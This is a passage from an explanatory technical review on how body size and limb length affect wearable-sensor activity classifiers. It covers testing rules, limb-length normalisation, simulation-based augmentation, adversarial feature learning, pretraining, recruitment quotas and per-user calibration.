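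In *Dynamic Body-Garment Simulation to Characterise Wearable Activity Recognition Performance*, Häusler, Uhlenberg and Amft gave eight simulated people, including very short and very tall ones, the same computer-generated movements and trained a network on the resulting data. Its accuracy on real recordings, averaged over six activities, was 69.3% with sensors on the body and 76.3% with sensors on tight clothing. They left the short bodies out of the tight-clothing data because the simulated clothes hung loose on them. Short bodies were evidently not essential for good average accuracy, but clothing and the range of body sizes changed together, so the comparison can't show what the short bodies contributed.

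### Counting the labels that change

A developer with a fitted simulator can simulate a set of windows at the person's own limb lengths, simulate them again with longer or shorter limbs, and count how many labels change. The developer has to simulate both sets because switching from real to simulated readings can itself change labels. New random noise can also change labels, so the developer should simulate the original body twice to measure how many labels change from noise alone.

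Suppose, again with invented numbers, that new noise alone changes 12 labels out of 1,000 and lengthening the arms by 24% changes 85. Of those 85, 60 go from right to wrong, 10 from wrong to right, and 15 from one wrong label to another, so accuracy falls by 5 points. Reporting only the 85 changes would overstate the effect, and reporting only the 5-point drop would leave out some of the instability, so both numbers are worth including.

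A classifier can be right to change its label when arm length changes. If a person holds a hand just below the top of the head, a longer arm at the same joint angles may raise the hand above the head, which makes "hand above head" the correct label. The developer has to work out the correct label again for any action whose definition involves a position.

Keeping the joint angles and timing fixed is also an assumption about how people move, one of the three compared earlier for arms of different lengths. The choice of assumption can reverse the result. The table shows what a simulator would give for the 0.62 m arm under each assumption, if "slow" and "fast" are defined relative to the wearer.

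| How the longer arm moves | Acceleration, slow and fast swing (cut-off 9.76 m/s²) | Rotation speed, slow and fast swing (cut-off 4.4 rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Same rotation | 9.92 and 14.28: slow swing wrong | 4.0 and 4.8: both right |
| Time grows with square root of length | 8.0 and 11.52: both right | 3.6 and 4.3: fast swing wrong |
| Same hand speed | 6.45 and 9.29: fast swing wrong | 3.2 and 3.9: fast swing wrong |

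A developer who ran only the first version would reject the accelerometer rule and approve the gyroscope rule. Running both versions would show that each rule fails under one of them. To simulate the other two assumptions, the developer plays the joint rotations back more slowly, so that they take 11% longer for the square-root rule and 24% longer for equal hand speed.

Some actions need new joint angles as well. At the original angles, a longer arm would overshoot a box on a shelf. In walking, longer legs take longer steps, so the feet slide along the floor if the hips still follow their recorded path. Yin and colleagues avoid this by treating a foot as planted when it moves less than 0.5 cm between frames and shifting the whole body to keep that foot in place.

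### A pass or fail rule

A developer who runs several tests and then decides which ones count can nearly always find a reason to release the product. The rule therefore has to exist before the results do. For example, the classifier passes only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. In the body-size hold-out, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the size-related loss is below 5 points.
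2. In simulation, accuracy falls by less than 5 points for the shortest and longest limbs among the intended users, under all three timing assumptions.

The first condition uses the upper end of the interval because a rule based on "no significant loss" would be easier to pass with a small study, in which few losses are significant. Suppose the loss in the invented hold-out varies between the 20 people with a standard deviation of 6 points. The interval for the 6-point loss then runs from 3.2 to 8.8, and the classifier fails. With a loss of 1 point, the interval would end at 3.8 and the classifier would pass. With a loss of 3 points, the interval would end at 5.8 and the classifier would fail, although it might pass in a larger study. The results for all 20 people come from one trained model, so the developer should train it several times from different random starting points and average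 the results.

The 5-point limit is only an example. The right limit depends on how much harm an error would do, so a program that detects falls needs a stricter one than a program that counts push-ups. Ul Haq and colleagues mark a 75% accuracy threshold in one of their charts but say that it has no clinical, regulatory or operational basis, so a threshold like that would be a poor choice. If the classifier fails and the developer changes it, the next test needs new people, because the changes may work only for the first 20.

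The hold-out test should count most in the decision to deploy, because it measures errors on real people whose height or arm length is outside the training range. The regression, channel removal and probe are more useful for finding why a classifier fails than for deciding whether to approve it.

| Test | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Body-size hold-out | Recruiting short and tall people; retraining many times | Failures beyond the sizes tested; whether height, arm length or a related trait is responsible |
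| Regression on limb length | Little computation, but 85 to 170 people | Moderate effects in small groups; failures that appear only when the training group lacks a body size |
| Channel removal | Retraining for each set of channels | Body-size information that the network can get from the remaining channels |
| Predicting height from internal features | Little computation, but needs new people of known height | Whether the classifier uses height; errors from features that don't reveal height on their own |
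| Resizing the body in simulation | Motion capture or video alongside the sensors; fitting the simulator | Changes in how people of other sizes move; flaws in the simulation |

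## Which changes to the data or the model reduce the dependence?

Most remedies for a classifier that fails the body-size hold-out raise average accuracy on new people, but that doesn't show that they help people of unusual size. Researchers have tested only one remedy, the correction for body shape by Yin and colleagues, on people of very different heights, and that system reconstructs posture rather than classifying actions.

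### Dividing by limb length

The obvious remedy for the arm-swing program is to divide the wrist acceleration by the wearer's arm length. The software has to subtract gravity first, which it can do by estimating the watch's tilt and calculating how much of gravity falls on each axis. A tilt error of 5 degrees leaves about 0.85 m/s² of gravity in the signal. Without the subtraction, even a motionless watch gives a reading that depends on arm length, because 9.8 m/s² becomes 19.6 after division by 0.50 m and 15.8 after division by 0.62 m.

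After gravity is removed, a steady swing of a straight arm produces an acceleration of $r\omega^2$, and dividing by $r$ leaves $\omega^2$. The volunteers' slow and fast swings become 16.0 and 23.0, so the new cut-off, halfway between them, is 19.5. The table shows the results for the man with the 0.62 m arm if "slow" and "fast" are relative to the wearer.

| How the longer arm moves | Slow and fast swing before dividing (cut-off 9.76) | Slow and fast swing after dividing (cut-off 19.5) |
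|---|---|---|
| Same rotation | 9.92 and 14.28: slow swing wrong | 16.0 and 23.0: both right |
| Time grows with square root of length | 8.0 and 11.52: both right | 12.9 and 18.6: fast swing wrong |
| Same hand speed | 6.45 and 9.29: fast swing wrong | 10.4 and 15.0: fast swing wrong |

Dividing acceleration by arm length removes the dependence on body size if long and short arms turn at the same rate. But if people with longer arms swing them more slowly, as longer pendulums do, the acceleration is the same for everyone, and dividing it by arm length creates a dependence on body size.

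Self-paced walking is close to this case, because step times grow roughly with the square root of leg length. *The scaling or ontogeny of human gait kinetics and walk-run transition* therefore adjusts the time a leg takes to swing forward by that square root:

$$\hat{T} = T\sqrt{\frac{g}{L}}$$

Accelerations need no adjustment for length at all if walkers follow the square-root rule.

A developer could try to measure the right correction for limb length. If movement time grows as $L^p$, acceleration grows as $L^{1-2p}$, so the slope of a plot of log acceleration against log limb length estimates $1-2p$. A slope of 1 means that acceleration should be divided by limb length, and a slope of 0 means that it needs no correction. Estimating the slope precisely takes many volunteers. If arm lengths vary by 7.5% and accelerations vary by another 20% for unrelated reasons, the 95% confidence interval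 with 30 volunteers extends about 1 in either direction, which is too wide to distinguish a slope of 0 from a slope of 1. With 120 volunteers it extends about 0.5.

Positions are easier to correct than accelerations because timing doesn't affect them. *Discovery and recognition of motion primitives in human activities* (2017) divides the path of each joint by the length of the limb it belongs to. This is correct for movements made with the same joint angles, at any speed. It is also better than dividing everything by height, since people of equal height can have different arm lengths.

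### Rotation and joint angles

Another option is to use signals that don't contain limb length, such as the gyroscope's reading of rotation speed. With pendulum timing, however, rotation speed still falls as limbs get longer. The developer could correct for that by multiplying it by $\sqrt{r/g}$, but the square of the result is $r\omega^2/g$, the wrist acceleration in units of gravity, which the accelerometer already measures.

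Joint angles don't depend on limb length or pace. With one sensor on the upper arm and one on the forearm, software can calculate the elbow angle from their orientations. A 90-degree bend is the same in a child and a tall adult. This method requires a second sensor, and the orientation estimates drift over time. Angles alone also can't distinguish a slow swing from a fast one. Adding their rate of change would fix this, but the features would then depend on pace again.

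Joint angles work best when the action is a posture or a gesture. When the action has a target in the room, such as putting a box on a shelf, people of different sizes use different joint angles for the same task, so the height of the hand above the floor is a more stable measure. None of the papers discussed here compared angles with accelerations as classifier inputs for people of different heights.

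### Simulating more varied movement

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of recordings to the training data. A common method multiplies every reading in a window by a random factor. This does not accurately imitate a longer arm because, as Oishi and colleagues point out, it scales gravity too. At the lowest point of the volunteers' slow swing, the watch reads $8.0 + 9.8 = 17.8$ m/s². An arm 24% longer, turning at the same rate, would give $9.92 + 9.8 = 19.7$ m/s², but multiplying the original reading by 1.24 gives 22.1 m/s². The method also raises the gyroscope reading by 24%, when it should stay the same.

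Changing the speed of a recording has a similar problem. If someone makes the same movement twice as fast, the gyroscope readings double and the accelerations due to movement quadruple, but squeezing the recorded signal into half the time doesn't change the size of either.

Oishi and colleagues avoided these errors by changing the inputs to the WIMUSim simulator and recalculating the sensor readings. They scaled the joint angles, changed the playback speed, moved or turned the sensors, and varied the sensors' noise and constant errors. They then trained two neural networks on three public datasets, REALDISP, REALWORLD and MM-Fit, and compared each change with its conventional counterpart. Macro-F1 was 3.7 points higher on average with the simulated changes than with the conventional ones, and at most 13 points higher.

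These gains are relative to conventional augmentation, not to training without augmentation, and some of them may come from the settings used. For sensor orientation, the conventional method rotated the signal by up to 180 degrees about every axis, while the simulator mostly stayed within 25 degrees. The conventional method might have done better with a smaller limit. Oishi and colleagues also report the best of several settings for most methods, and the test groups were small, with five people in REALDISP and three in REALWORLD.

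Training with the simulated variations also required up to 60% fewer people than training with conventional augmentation. On REALWORLD, networks trained with simulated variations needed data from two people to do better than networks trained on all ten without augmentation, while networks trained with conventional augmentation needed data from five.

The study left limb lengths unchanged. In REALWORLD and MM-Fit it swapped sensor placements between people, which slightly changes the distance from joint to sensor but also changes the sensor's orientation. The researchers did not report accuracy by height. The method also requires video or motion capture recorded alongside the sensor data, which many existing datasets lack.

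Varying limb length in the training data should help. If a simulator gives the volunteers arms from 0.40 to 0.62 m and keeps their rotation the same, slow swings produce 6.4 to 9.9 m/s² and fast ones 9.2 to 14.3 m/s². Because these ranges overlap, no cut-off on acceleration sorts every swing correctly, but the gyroscope cut-off still does. Training on the augmented recordings therefore favours the gyroscope, which training on the original recordings did not. This assumes that arm length doesn't affect how fast people swing. If real people with long arms swing more slowly, the simulation has pushed the network towards the wrong rule.

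Yin and colleagues came closest to trying this when they retrained an existing posture system on simulated bodies between 0.8 and 2.0 m tall, without giving it each body's height. On simulated bodies of child height, the average joint error rose from 6.9 to 9.7 cm. One likely reason is that a small kick by an adult and a big kick by a child can produce similar accelerations, so the system had to produce different outputs from similar inputs.

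Yin and colleagues use a person's body shape to convert the accelerations to those of a standard adult in the same pose before they reach the posture system. The error was 5.2 cm with the full body shape and 5.6 cm with only the person's height, so height alone accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. An activity classifier could use the same conversion if each user entered their height, but Yin and colleagues did not test such a classifier.

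### Training the network to hide who is moving

Height and arm length are fixed traits of a person, so features that don't reveal who is moving shouldn't reveal body size either. Adversarial training aims to produce such features. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to identify the person from the classifier's internal features, and trains the feature extractor, the part of the classifier that computes those features, to make the discriminator fail.

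Souza Leite and Xiao (2020), in *Improving Cross-Subject Activity Recognition via Adversarial Learning*, combined adversarial learning with synthetic data representing artificial people. To create the data, they trained one network to extract the characteristics that vary between people and another to extract the rest, then randomly altered the first set and recombined the two. On the PAMAP2 recordings, the full procedure raised the F1 score on new people by nearly 10% for one classifier and about 5% for a stronger one. The paper lists skill, speed, fatigue and shifting sensors among the causes of differences between people, but not body size.

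*Adversarial Deep Feature Extraction Network for User Independent Human Activity Recognition* (Suh, Fortes Rey and Lukowicz, 2021) trained a discriminator to identify the person. Accuracy on PAMAP2 rose from 81.9% without the discriminator to 85.7% with the full method. However, the full method also trained on unlabelled recordings from the test person, which a developer wouldn't have before release. Without those recordings, accuracy was 83.5%.

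A discriminator that names people needs another output for every new volunteer. Calatrava-Nicolás, Miyauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, replaced it with a yes-or-no question about two windows of the same activity: did they come from the same person? Training has three steps:

1. The feature extractor trains together with a reconstructor, which has to rebuild the original window from the features. This keeps the features from losing too much of the signal.
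2. The activity classifier and the discriminator join in, each learning its own task from labelled data.
3. The feature extractor and the discriminator take turns. The extractor changes its features so that windows from different people look as if they came from one person, and the discriminator then adapts to the new features.

In the last step the extractor minimises

$$0.1\,L_A + 0.7\,L_R + 0.2\,L_C, \qquad L_A = -\log D(x_a, x_b)$$

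where $L_C$ is the classification error, $L_R$ the reconstruction error, and $D(x_a, x_b)$ the probability the discriminator gives to "same person" for two windows that really come from different people. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 under leave-one-subject-out testing, including results for the older kinds of discriminator in the same system.

| Dataset | People | Before step 3 | Discriminator names the person | Same person or not, any activity | Same person or not, same activity |
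|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 8 | 82.3 | 78.7 | 76.4 | 86.4 |
| REALDISP | 17 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| MHEALTH | 10 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.7 |

Step 3 lasts 150 passes through the data and step 2 only 10, so some of the gain may come from longer training. But longer training can't fully explain the gain on PAMAP2, where both older discriminators lowered the score. The new discriminator brought the held-out person's features closer to those of the training group for nearly every activity in PAMAP2 and REALDISP. Scores on PAMAP2 still varied between people, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

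Neither Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues tested whether accuracy depended on height. The method also may not remove a dependence on arm length when the dataset is small, because adversarial training can only remove differences that exist within the training group. In the arm-swing example, all the volunteers have 0.50 m arms, so their accelerations are identical and the discriminator cannot use them to tell the volunteers apart. Training would therefore not penalize the extractor for using acceleration, and the program would still fail on the man with the long arm.

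### When body size carries real information

Hiding body size limits a classifier's accuracy if people with one label differ in size from people with another. In the imaginary clinic, 80 of the 100 patients were short and 80 of the 100 controls were tall. If a classifier's output must reveal nothing about height, it has to call the same share of short and tall people ill, say half of each. It then misses at least 30 of the 80 short patients and wrongly calls at least 30 of the 80 tall controls ill. Its accuracy at that clinic can't exceed 70%, even if the movements identify the disease perfectly.

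Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, prove a general version of this. Features can't both hide the person completely and give the best possible accuracy when

$$I(d;y) > H(y \mid x)$$

Here $I(d;y)$ is how much knowing the person $d$ reveals about the label $y$, and $H(y \mid x)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the sensor data $x$ are known. When the label is a diagnosis, the left side is as large as it can be, because each person has only one diagnosis. Features that carry no information about the person then carry none about the disease.

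Their solution is to let the features contain only as much information about the person as the label does. In the clinic, the features could indicate that someone is a patient, and therefore probably short, but they couldn't distinguish a short patient from a tall one. Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues compare only windows with the same label, which serves a similar purpose.

The problem can also arise in activity recognition. Akuzawa and colleagues used WISDM, a set of phone recordings of 36 people. Some unathletic volunteers had skipped jogging and stairs, and others had taken part before the researchers added certain activities. On people who were not in the training data, an ordinary network was 84.0% accurate, standard adversarial training 83.8%, and their own version 84.4%. The standard errors were 0.3 to 0.4 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The result suggests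 that hiding the person's identity from the model neither helps nor harms accuracy much on this dataset. Akuzawa and colleagues did not analyse height.

Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on where the classifier will run. If patients are shorter than the controls because of the disease or its treatment, as boys with Duchenne often are, height may remain informative at other hospitals. If the difference comes only from how one clinic recruited its controls, the accuracy gained from height would not have carried over to other hospitals anyway.

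### Pretraining

In *On the Components That Enable Robust Generalization in HAR Models* (2026), Napoli and Borin compared three kinds of remedy on the same data. They trained four neural networks on five smartphone datasets at a time and tested them on a sixth. The first remedy was self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learned to match each window with a frequency-based description of the same window, without activity labels, before learning the activities. The second, MixStyle, randomly blended the average level and spread of internal features from different windows. The third, DIFEX, is a training objective that pushes features from different datasets toward similar statistics.

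Pretraining raised average accuracy by almost 2 points, while MixStyle lowered it by about 0.4 points and DIFEX by about 3.1. The average gain somewhat overstates the benefit of pretraining, which helped most where DIFEX had lowered accuracy. With ordinary training, pretraining raised accuracy from 65.7% to 66.8%. It used only the five training datasets, so it added no new people, unlike the UK Biobank pretraining, which helped older adults much more.

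Napoli and Borin's test of DIFEX suggests that gains from special training objectives on one dataset may not carry over to new phones and recording procedures. It is not a direct test of adversarial training, because DIFEX has no discriminator. They held out whole datasets and did not separate people by size.

Pretraining may matter more for gestures, where labelled data are scarce and arm length is more likely to cause errors. In *UniMotion*, Khanna, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on unlabelled recordings of everyday activities. They hid short stretches of the signal, mostly in the brief burst of movement that defines an action, and trained the network to fill them in. After further training on 10% of the labelled gestures, the network averaged 85% accuracy over about 13 gestures. The tests covered watches and earbuds, and blind and sighted users, but did not examine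 differences in body size.

It isn't clear that pretraining makes a network less dependent on body size. Wang and colleagues found that pretrained features can reveal the wearer's sex almost perfectly. A classifier trained on those features could use body size to correct its readings or as a shortcut.

### Recruiting for a range of sizes

Recruiting short and tall people is the only change that also provides the people needed to test the other changes. *Scaling laws in wearable human activity recognition* and *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* reach different conclusions about how much the number of people matters, but neither result is about body size. Adding 50 students of average height probably won't help someone with a 0.62 m arm much.

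A developer can instead set quotas, for example equal numbers of short, medium and tall people within each sex, so that height does not track sex in the data. If only two of 40 volunteers have long arms, they hardly affect the average error that training minimises, so giving their windows extra weight may also help. The closest evidence on weighting is the 0.9% gain from favouring people similar to the wearer, but that similarity was based on age and body weight as well as height.

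Recruitment has a limit that no number of volunteers can overcome. If fast swings are $k$ times as fast as slow ones and everyone turns the arm at the same rates, a single cut-off on acceleration can work for the whole group only when

$$\frac{r_{\text{longest}}}{r_{\text{shortest}}} < k^2$$

For $k = 1.2$, the longest arm can be up to 44% longer than the shortest. That covers nearly all adults, going by the 34% range of upper arm lengths in the US figures. Adding a few long-armed volunteers to the training data will move the cut-off to the right place. For $k = 1.1$, the limit is only 21%, so the classifier needs the gyroscope or the wearer's arm length as an extra input. A product for both children and adults will reach the limit sooner because their arm lengths vary more.

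### Calibrating for each user

Software can estimate arm length from a short calibration, using the acceleration and rotation speed of a straight-arm swing. The shoulder has to stay fairly still, but a faster swing reduces the error from its movement. If that movement adds 0.5 m/s² to the acceleration, the estimate is off by 3 cm at 4 rad/s and by 1.4 cm at 6 rad/s.

Recording the user's actions is more reliable than measuring the arm, because it also captures how the user moves. Suppose the man with the 0.62 m arm records one slow swing and one fast swing, and the program sets its cut-off halfway between them. The cut-off is then 12.1 m/s² if he turns his arm as fast as the volunteers, 9.76 m/s² if he has pendulum timing, and 7.87 m/s² if he matches their hand speed. It is right in all three cases, and nobody has to know which one applies.

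This may partly explain why about five minutes of labelled data helped the construction workers with the weakest results so much, although Ul Haq and colleagues did not report the workers' heights or test calibration by body size. Calibration requires the user to perform every action correctly, and perhaps to repeat some of them when the watch goes back on in a different position. That is demanding for a watch with 16 activities and unworkable for a fall detector, because the user would have to fall.
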